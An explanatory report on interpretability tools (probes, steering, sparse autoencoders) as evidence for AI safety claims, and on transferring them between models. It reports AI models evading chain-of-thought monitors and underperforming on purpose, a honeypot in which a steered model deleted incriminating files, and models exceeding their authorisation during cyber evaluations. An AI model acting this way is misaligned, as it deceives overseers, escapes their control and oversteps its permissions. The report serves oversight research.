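# Interpretability evidence for AI safety claims, and what tools transferred between models must show

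## How researchers read and change a model's internal activations

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its outputs. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists many times, and ends with a probability for each possible next word. Researchers can record the numbers at any stage. If they have the model's weights (its learned parameters), they can also change the numbers partway through and see how this affects the output.

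For most of its history, interpretability research has aimed to explain fully how networks work. Developers and outside evaluators now also want to use it to support safety claims, which are statements about a model's behaviour or dispositions that deployment or oversight decisions rely on, such as "this model is not deceiving its users in this setting". *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes this shift at the AI company Anthropic, whose interpretability team now favours work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Researchers build most of their tools on one particular model, and those tools may not support claims about a different one.

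### The residual stream

Most large language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately.

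A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at some token after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is whatever that layer computes, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

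and the final vector is the embedding plus the contributions of all the layers. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and token. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, lists the sizes for several small open models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 residual-stream activations and about 13 million numbers.

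Because layers only add, whatever one layer writes into the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. An outside change to the stream at a middle layer therefore reaches every layer after it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no privileged set of axes. Rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So the 17th number in an activation need not mean anything by itself, and there is no reason to expect it to match the 17th number in another model.

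### Concepts as directions

Particular combinations of the numbers can still carry meaning. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction (a vector) in activation space. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present, and several concepts combine by addition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) separates a weak version, in which some concepts work this way, from a strong version, in which all do. The success of the tools below supports the weak version, but the strong version is false for at least some models.

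The simplest way to find a direction is to take the difference of means. Suppose each of a model's activations had only two numbers, and a researcher recorded the activations for two true statements and two false ones.

| Statement | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 1) | 10 |
| True | (5, 3) | 18 |
| False | (1, 2) | 5 |
| False | (1, 0) | 3 |

The true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (1, 1). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives the direction (3, 1). An activation's score is its dot product with this direction, which is found by multiplying the two number by number and adding up the results. The first true statement scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. The point halfway between the two averages, (2.5, 1.5), scores 9, so 9 is a sensible cutoff. A new activation of (4, 1) scores 13 and counts as "true".

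Researchers do the same with thousands of numbers and many more examples. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) did it with simple factual statements in Llama 2 and compared the result with logistic regression, the standard statistical method for finding a boundary between two classes. Logistic regression can tilt its boundary to reduce interference from another concept that overlaps with truth. This may not hurt its accuracy, but the direction it yields is no longer quite the truth direction. They found both kinds of direction from statements about which country a city is in, then added each to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations on false statements about Spanish vocabulary. They scored the effect from 0 (nothing changes) to 1 (the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones). The logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference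 of means scored 0.77, although the two were about equally accurate as classifiers.

Later work has narrowed the finding. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that some language models have no consistent truth direction, and that whether one exists depends on how capable the model is. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) adds that the directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts and fail when judging a statement requires intermediate computation.

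### Probes, steering and ablation

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from a model's activations. It is trained on labeled activations and then gives a score or a yes-or-no answer for new ones. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) uses a probe to study a harmless habit of Llama 3.3 70B, asking a clarifying question instead of answering. The model did this for 42 of 100 requests with a slightly odd premise, such as drafting an unkind message. From the 8,192 activation values at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe predicted whether it would ask a question. Its balanced accuracy was 0.87 on prompts outside its training set. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two classes, so guessing gets 0.5.) Some of that success comes from the prompts themselves. A second probe, on a far smaller Llama model that had produced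 none of the responses, still reached 0.72, presumably because the requests that drew questions were more ambiguous.

Steering means adding a direction to the activations to change what the model does. A direction and a strength go in, and altered text comes out:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets how hard to push, and which way. In the toy example, adding (3, 1) to the false statement at (1, 2) moves it to (4, 3), which scores 15 and lands well on the "true" side. Jalal-Kamali took the difference of means between the two kinds of response and added it at layer 40 of 80. On 50 prompts kept out of the fitting, the model asked clarifying questions 40% of the time without steering, 86% with the strongest push towards asking, and never with the strongest push away. Those were large pushes, about as long as a typical activation at that layer.

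Steering can reduce a model's accuracy and change behaviours it wasn't meant to affect. Raj looked for the most effective steering strength for seven behaviours in four models, subject to a limit on how much accuracy the model could lose on three standard benchmarks, and then tested the chosen settings on fresh data. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% with a limit of three points. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tracked 67 behaviours in three models and found that side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering one behaviour up may strengthen a second, while steering the second up weakens the first.

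Ablation removes a component or a direction from the computation, and researchers observe how the model behaves without it. To ablate a direction, they subtract from each activation the part that lies along that direction. The toy activation (4, 1) becomes (0.1, −0.3), which scores exactly 0. Both false statements scored higher than that, so ablation does not necessarily leave an activation at a neutral midpoint. Jalal-Kamali removed the clarifying-question direction at all 80 layers, and the number of questions fell from 21 in 50 prompts to 9. With the two halves of the data swapped, it fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23, though it changed the wording of most responses. The model still asked clarifying questions on a few prompts after the direction was removed, so the direction accounts for most of the habit but not all of it.

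### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

Probes and difference-of-means directions only find concepts that someone has already thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a few active features out of many. An activation $x$ goes in, and out come a long list of feature strengths $z$, nearly all of them zero, and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of the original. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) gives a common form of the training objective:

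$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many features active at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each feature has its own direction, which researchers can use for steering like any other direction. The main setup in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes an activation of 512 numbers from Pythia-70M, a tiny research model, and represents it with 64 active features out of 4,096. It uses more features than the activation has numbers because models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which works as long as few concepts come up at the same time.

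A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can leave out information that affects a model's predictions when it reconstructs the model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million features. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also cite evidence that the features an SAE learns depend on its training text. SAEs trained on general web-style text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had one.

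A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular task, together with an account of what each piece does. To find one, researchers start with a task and pairs of inputs that call for different answers. They then swap activations from one input into the model's run on the other, piece by piece, to see which swaps change the answer. Marks and Tegmark used this method to decide where in the model to look for a representation of truth. They took a prompt saying that Chicago is in Canada and swapped in activations from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. The activations that affected the answer fell into three groups: one probably representing the city, one at the end of the sentence, and one encoding the model's answer. In a full circuit study, researchers also explain each piece and check that the circuit by itself behaves like the whole model on the task. Sharkey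 and colleagues warn that a circuit can match the model well on average but badly on individual inputs, which is a problem for safety work because the inputs of most concern may be rare.

### How to score a detector

A probe for deception needs to be tested on how well it tells deceptive replies from honest ones. Suppose it gives four deceptive replies scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest replies scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1. If it flags every reply that scores above 0.5, it flags three of the four deceptive replies, a detection rate of 75%, and one of the five honest ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but lowers the detection rate to 50%.

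AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without fixing an alarm level. It is the probability that a random deceptive reply scores higher than a random honest one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one deceptive and one honest reply, and the deceptive reply scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random guessing would give 0.5. Jalal-Kamali's difference-of-means direction had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.96 on the two halves of the data.

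A detector can have a high AUROC and still be unusable. If one reply in a thousand is deceptive and the detector above runs on 100,000 replies with a threshold of 0.5, it flags 75 of the 100 deceptive replies and 19,980 of the 99,900 honest ones.

### Evidence from outside and inside the model

Most safety testing relies on black-box evidence, which comes from a model's outputs and written reasoning, rather than white-box evidence, which comes from its activations. Black-box evidence is easier to get, and outside evaluators often have nothing else because probing and steering require access to a model's weights. Jalal-Kamali tested six models but could not use these methods on four of them for this reason. But written reasoning can be missing. On 99 of 100 prompts that pressed for its reasoning, GPT-5 gave the answer without showing it.

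Lindsey expects black-box methods to become less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Activations can sometimes reveal information that a model's written output leaves out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction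 but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

### Four kinds of safety claim

People try to support four kinds of safety claims with white-box evidence. The most modest is that a representation is present, for example that Llama's activations contain information about whether it will ask a clarifying question. A probe can support this claim. A stronger claim is that the representation causes a behaviour, and supporting it requires an intervention such as steering or ablation. The third is that a monitor catches a behaviour at a stated rate, for instance 75% of deceptive replies with 20% false positives. This claim holds only for traffic like that used to measure those rates. The fourth is that a model lacks a disposition, such as a tendency to deceive its overseers.

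It is hardest to show that a model lacks a disposition, because a search that finds nothing covers only the concepts and situations the researchers thought to test. The model might represent the disposition in a form their tools miss, or act on it only in circumstances they never tried. Sharkey and colleagues note that it is difficult to confirm that a set of learned features captures every worrying pattern of reasoning.

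## Why tools that work on several models would matter for oversight

Developers watch for misconduct mainly by reading what a model writes. Most frontier models produce a chain of thought, or written reasoning, before they answer or act. A second model, the monitor, reads this reasoning and the model's actions and flags anything suspicious. The method works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters, and two of the strongest models of 2026 do this less reliably than the models before them.

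### Written reasoning is getting harder to monitor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past OpenAI's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, OpenAI's report on its tests of the model, as saying that monitorability was "significantly lower" than Sol's for most lengths of output.

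OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes this to the model having more control over what it writes on simple tasks and solving problems in fewer written steps. Complex tasks still seem to require written reasoning that Astra struggles to conceal. OpenAI also found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text.

These tests mostly measured what Astra can hide when told to, not how often it hides things unprompted. OpenAI has some reassuring evidence about its unprompted behaviour. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. But if the flagging system relied on written reasoning, part of that drop could come from reasoning that reveals less. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that the company's ability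 to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and notes that OpenAI still depends mainly on it.

Claude Mythos 5.2 leaves more of its reasoning unwritten, so a monitor that reads its chain of thought can miss something even if the model conceals nothing. Whether reasoning is concealed or just unwritten, the activations may still contain evidence of it. Lindsey gives this as a reason to improve and deploy monitors that read activations directly, and OpenAI also concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

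### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic had already used interpretability evidence to check its own safety tests in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model works for a company and learns from emails that a compliance scan will soon expose the model's own misconduct. During a maintenance window, it could delete the incriminating files without leaving a log entry.

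Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of the 100 scenarios, but in over 80% of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Its good behavior might therefore have depended on cues that real situations lack.

To find out, the researchers picked 14 directions in activation space that seemed related to test awareness. Ten were SAE features. Four of these had become more active on misalignment tests as training progressed, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content". The researchers found the other six less systematically, for example by checking which features were active when the model remarked on being tested. The remaining four directions each came from a single pair of short prompts. For one, they recorded the activation at the last token of "The following is a fictional scenario." and subtracted the activation for the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".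 They then steered the model away from each direction in turn, at every token, and reran the tests.

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model remark less often that it was being tested. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions. Most directions produced misaligned actions at rates of 1% to 5% or had no effect, and the highest rate was 8% to 9%.

| Test | Model wrote that it was a test (no steering) | Misaligned actions (no steering) | Misaligned actions (test awareness suppressed) |
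|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The sabotage test had 50 prompts, so "a few percent" means one or a few cases. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts. So Sonnet 4.5 did better than its predecessor even with test awareness suppressed.

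To check whether any hard push on the activations makes the model behave badly, the researchers steered it along ten random SAE features, scaled to the same size as the chosen ones. The model took no misaligned actions, and its remarks about testing fell by less than with the chosen features. This control is weaker for the four directions built from pairs of prompts, because the researchers left those at their original lengths, which varied.

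There are other reasons to doubt the steering evidence. The team tuned the steering strengths by hand to get the largest visible effect without garbling the text. In one example, the steered model deleted the files without writing any reasoning about whether it should. Claude usually writes such reasoning when it misbehaves without steering, so steering may simply have impaired its reasoning. A direction could also mix test awareness with something closer to ethics. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because the prompt pairs mention nothing good or bad, but cannot rule it out.

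The researchers also checked whether the features mattered without steering. They took 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot of the model (a copy saved partway through training) and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the rest, the activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance. Test awareness probably plays some part in the model's ordinary behaviour, but these features account for little of the variation.

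Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) later gave a simpler account of the result in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, writing that Sonnet 4.5 was deliberately choosing the ethical action in order to pass, and that steering revealed a misalignment rate of roughly 8%. That figure is the highest of 14 results on one of the tests, and picking the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate an effect. Anthropic also points out that strategic deception is not needed to explain the finding, because recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles. The experiment supports the narrower claim that some of the model's good conduct on some tests depended on its recognising them, but it does not show how often the model would misbehave in real use.

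### Working out why a model misbehaved

Internal evidence can also help after an incident. In the summer of 2026, Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, which developers and testers run with the models' cyber safeguards switched off (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In three incidents, which Anthropic reported on 30 July, a misconfigured test environment had let the models reach the internet. In a fourth, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model exceeded its authorisation.

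noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* compares the diagnosis Anthropic published in July with its revised one from September. In July, Anthropic took the models' written reasoning as a guide to what they believed. For the September version, it generated fresh continuations of the transcripts and analysed the models' activations, and it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own words. The revised diagnosis is biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a tendency to continue a task even when this could cause harm.

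In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its activations indicate awareness at the time that the actions are transgressive. A model that misjudges what it may do needs clearer rules, but these will probably not help much if the model represents an action as forbidden and takes it anyway.

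Anthropic searched the training of Mythos 5 for the source of the model's biased reasoning but could not find a single root cause. It did find that biased reasoning had become less common across Anthropic's released models over time.

### The dispute over interpretability's value

Some researchers doubt that this kind of evidence will ever be very convincing. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that nobody can usefully explain such systems part by part. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture how the model works, the model would not need to be so large. A short explanation also has to leave out rare cases, where safety failures often occur.

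They also point to past interpretability methods and findings that did poorly when tested. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, barely changed when researchers randomized some of the network's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared when researchers tried a different dataset. A months-long Google DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla found components that seemed to perform a particular task, but they did worse when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind also found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

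Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Many of the probes and steering directions that safety researchers use already work this way. The argument about size is strong against a complete explanation of a model, but the Sonnet 4.5 experiment needed only evidence that a few directions affected a particular behaviour. The BERT example is more troubling for these tools because it shows that a neuron's apparent meaning can vanish when the dataset changes, and a direction could likewise lose its meaning in a different model.

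A reader signing as John answered the essay with results from a small Llama model fine-tuned on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Of 15 SAE features that the fine-tuning introduced, 13 had almost no effect when removed, much as the critics would predict. Of five groups of features that tended to be active together, three had between two and seven times the effect of the best single feature. The example is small, but it suggests that researchers can also reach the higher-level patterns by starting from individual features.

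Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes the premise that networks are hopelessly tangled. Researchers came to believe this partly because almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, made sense. Cammarata blames flaws in the model's architecture, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret once ordinary later improvements fix those flaws. He calls this a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, an overseer who knew what each neuron responds to could not predict from that alone what the model would do in a rare situation.

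Google DeepMind's interpretability team has accepted part of the criticism. In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues announced a turn to "pragmatic" interpretability, saying that a near-complete account of how a network works still seems far out of reach. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but it was unclear what a given amount of error meant for any practical use. The team learned more from trying SAEs on real tasks, where it had expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data and found that this was mostly false. It now starts from a proxy task, a measurable problem chosen because solving it would be evidence of progress on safety. One example is suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested.

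*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises this programme on the grounds that interpretability methods carry overhead that competing black-box methods don't. It predicts that the work that survives will be whatever beats the baseline, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Its main example is natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and the description may be invented. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that important discoveries rarely come from people who pick problems by their expected benefit within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental.

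The pragmatic standard seems right for a claim that a monitor catches a known behaviour at a stated rate, because that claim is about performance on a task. It may be insufficient for a claim that a model lacks some disposition, where a deeper understanding of the model would help with cases that nobody thought to test.

### The case for carrying tools between models

Suppose that a developer has a probe or a steering direction that works. It works on one model, and that model will not be current for long. Anthropic published *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* on 9 June 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* in September and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on 9 November. If a team had started building and validating a tool for the June models and needed four months, it would have finished after their first replacement. (Fable and Mythos are the same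 underlying model with different safeguards, so one tool can serve both.)

Rebuilding interpretability tools for each model takes money and labour. Researchers have to train a new SAE, and someone has to work out what its features mean. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used an automated pipeline to label the features, and people overwrote some of the labels. Natural language autoencoders need even more training. Each consists of two copies of a model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who evaluated the method on three Claude models, train both copies with reinforcement learning. Simple probes need much less training, but they require labelled examples, and good examples of the conduct that worries overseers most are scarce. Transferring tools between models could save some of this labelling and training.

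Findings don't automatically carry over between models either. When Anthropic repeated the test-awareness experiment on an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 from the same training run, misaligned actions rose by more than they had in the finished model, and in some cases exceeded Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. Results also vary between released models. For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. In the cybersecurity incident assessment, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as an apparent outlier, with poor results on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness, which nobody could have predicted from an earlier Claude model.

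Safety arguments sometimes rely on earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to August, gives four grounds for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, one of which is the company's experience with previous models. It also lists as a limitation the possibility that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". A tool shown to measure the same thing in the old model and the new one would strengthen the argument from previous models, because the developer could check for continuity rather than assume it.

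Tools that work across models would matter even before a model is released. Lindsey wants interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour as it emerges in training, when the weights are constantly changing. Rebuilding and revalidating every tool at each snapshot would be impractical. The Sonnet 4.5 study in effect already relied on such transfer. To say that a feature became more active over training, the researchers had to assume that it meant the same thing at the start of that period as at the end.

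Outside evaluators and regulators also have reason to want such tools because they have to compare models from different developers. They can compare behaviour by giving every model the same prompts, but scores from internal tools are harder to compare. If one model's deception probe gives an average score of 9 and another's gives 15, the second model is not necessarily more deceptive, because scores scale with the length of the probe's direction and the size of the model's activations, and both can differ between models. A map between the two models (a function that predicts one model's activations from the other's on the same text) would let an evaluator apply one direction to both, though the map's accuracy would limit how reliable the comparison is.

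### The case against

Fitting a map requires running the same text through both models and recording the activations of each. But anyone who can record the new model's activations can usually also run labelled examples through it and fit a native probe, meaning one built directly on that model. With access to the weights, they can find native steering directions too. This can take very few prompts. Four of the directions in the Sonnet 4.5 study needed only two short prompts each. To study test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the same kind of suppression experiment directly on that model.

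Some native tools don't need labels. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out individual neurons in open models by what made them fire and what they contributed to the output. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally did better than keyword and similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered the models about as well as trained methods did. If results like these hold for frontier models, transferring tools between models will save less labour.

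An evaluator can also compare two models by building a native probe on each, using the same labelled examples and procedure, and then measuring how well each probe separates the same held-out examples. This requires no map between the models, so it avoids the errors a map would introduce.

Neither approach works for models that outsiders can reach only through an API that returns text but no activations. Even evaluators invited by a developer may not get activations. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report that deals with misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they based their review solely on the company's internal version of that report. A better transfer method would not have helped them, because they had no activations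 to apply it to. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. The company has since announced broader access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms in future.

The case for transfer is weaker than it first looks, but two reasons for it still hold. One is speed, since a transferred tool could provide a first screening on the day a new model or snapshot is ready, and native tools could replace it later.

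Tools that work on several models would also help when researchers can't collect labels on a new model. If researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave, they know which of its replies are deceptive and can use them to build a detector. They don't know this for a new frontier model, which is why they need a detector. They could train a copy of the new model to misbehave, but this takes time and changes the activations they want to read. Transferring a detector from a model whose deceptive replies are known might then be the most practical option.

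But this is also where a transferred tool is hardest to check. The obvious check is to measure how much of a native tool's effect it reproduces. Without labels on the new model, there is no native tool to compare it with, so the evaluator has to rely on less direct evidence that the transferred tool still measures the same thing.

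## What correlations, interventions and counterfactuals each establish

An evaluator must know what a tool originally measured to check that it still measures the same thing after transfer. Researchers often call a direction "the honesty feature" or a circuit "the mechanism" when their experiments support a weaker claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this mismatch explains why many findings held in the original experiment but failed elsewhere. They want researchers to state findings in the language of causal inference, the study of when data can show that one thing causes another.

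### Saying what an experiment measures

An estimand is the quantity whose exact value would answer a research question. One estimand is how accurately a classifier can predict refusal from layer 20. Another is how much the refusal rate changes when someone adds a given vector at layer 20. A paper might describe measuring either one as finding a refusal direction. To measure the second, researchers also have to choose an intervention class, meaning the kinds of change they will make, such as adding the vector at several strengths or swapping in activations from other prompts.

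Hypotheses that make the same predictions for every experiment run so far form an equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues compare them to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. An estimand is identifiable if the evidence rules out all but one possible value for it.

Suppose that every positive review in a dataset is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant. A direction that separates the two groups might track sentiment or topic. More reviews of the same kind can show how accurately the direction separates the groups, but not which concept it tracks. Even a few negative film reviews would help, because they combine negative sentiment with the topic that had appeared only in positive reviews.

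### Refusal on the three rungs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply all three to a model's refusals of harmful requests.

For association, researchers record activations on prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered. They then ask whether a representation $h$ helps to predict refusal, $y$:

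$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

If a model refuses half of all prompts but 90% of those on which a probe of one layer fires, then refusal can be decoded from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might represent that a prompt mentions weapons, and this could affect both the probed layer and, by another route, the refusal. The probe would then predict refusal well even if the probed layer played no part in producing it.

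For intervention, researchers set the representation to a value $\tilde{h}$ of their own choosing, whatever the prompt would have produced, and let the rest of the model run. Pearl's notation for this is *do*, and the comparison is between

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h})) \quad \text{and} \quad p(y)$$

If refusals become more common, then changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. This does not show that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards). The result is also an average, so a rise from 50 refusals in 100 prompts to 60 could mean that 10 prompts changed to refusal, or that 30 changed to refusal and 20 changed away from it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) notes that a steering vector that works on average can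 have no effect on some samples and the opposite effect on others.

A counterfactual question is about a single case. The model complied with a harmful prompt $x_0$. Would it have refused if the representation had been different? Researchers look for a value $\tilde{h}$ such that

$$y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0) = \text{refusal}$$

If researchers find a change that would have made the model refuse on a particular run, they have established a counterfactual about that run. They cannot extend the finding to other prompts without a structural model, an account of which quantities inside the network depend on which others.

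A researcher can rerun a prompt through a neural network with the same random seed and one activation changed, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. Even so, Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims as unverifiable in practice, and they list it as an open question when swapping activations amounts to a true counterfactual. This is partly because it is hard to decide what to hold fixed, since the network recomputes everything downstream of the change. The rerun shows how the edit changes the model's response to that prompt. It shows what the model would have done "if it had recognised the request as harmful" only if the edit changes that recognition and nothing else.

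Many safety questions are counterfactual. One example is whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have behaved well in Anthropic's honeypots if it had not taken them for tests. Anthropic's steering experiment tested an intervention instead. It measured how often the model misbehaves when researchers suppress certain directions in its activations.

### What three common methods show

Joshi and colleagues compare the conclusions researchers want to draw from three popular methods with what the evidence supports. In each case, the desired conclusion is a counterfactual claim.

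| Method | Desired conclusion | What the evidence shows | Rung of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The features correspond to one unique set of concepts | The features reconstruct the training activations with few active at once | Association |
| Automatic description of a feature | The feature stands for the concept in the description | The description predicts when the feature is active on new text | Association |
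| Circuit discovery | This circuit is a key cause of the behaviour | Ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts | Intervention |

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label, so a language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description. A model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. Good predictions show that the description distinguishes passages where the feature is active from those where it isn't, but they don't show whether the rest of the network uses the feature.

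Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims in 50 papers, comparing the rung of evidence each method provides (correlation, intervention or counterfactual) with the rung the claim's wording implies. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports. That share probably overstates the problem, because the coders read verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" causally, and many researchers use them loosely.

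### Concepts that a probe can read but the model does not use

An activation contains a lot of information about the text it came from, but the model doesn't necessarily use all of it. A probe can also learn to combine pieces of information that the model itself doesn't combine.

Joshi and colleagues recount the history of the claim that the language model BERT represents parts of speech. Researchers often inferred this because a linear probe can read parts of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019) then trained similar probes on randomly assigned labels. These probes could also score highly, so some of their success came from memorising. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information that the part-of-speech probes relied on, and BERT's word predictions hardly got worse. They also found no correlation between how easily a probe could extract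 a property and how much the task depended on it.

A model may use a component even if ablating it changes nothing. If either of two components is enough to make a model refuse, removing one has no effect because the other still works. A researcher who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

### Interventions that work without finding the mechanism

Copying the activations of either component in this pair into a run where the model complied will produce a refusal. This shows only that the component is sufficient for refusal, but a researcher could mistake it for the refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues endorse an existing recommendation to test both adding the component's activations to a run without the behaviour and removing them from a run with it.

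Steering has a similar limit. A vector that reliably makes a model more polite gives researchers a way to control politeness, but it does not establish that the model has an internal politeness variable that it uses without steering. The vector may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut that the model's ordinary computation does not take. It may also be one of many that work. Braun compared seven types of training prompt for steering vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For the same behaviour, different prompt types gave vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well. One vector's success therefore cannot show that it lies along the direction the model itself uses.

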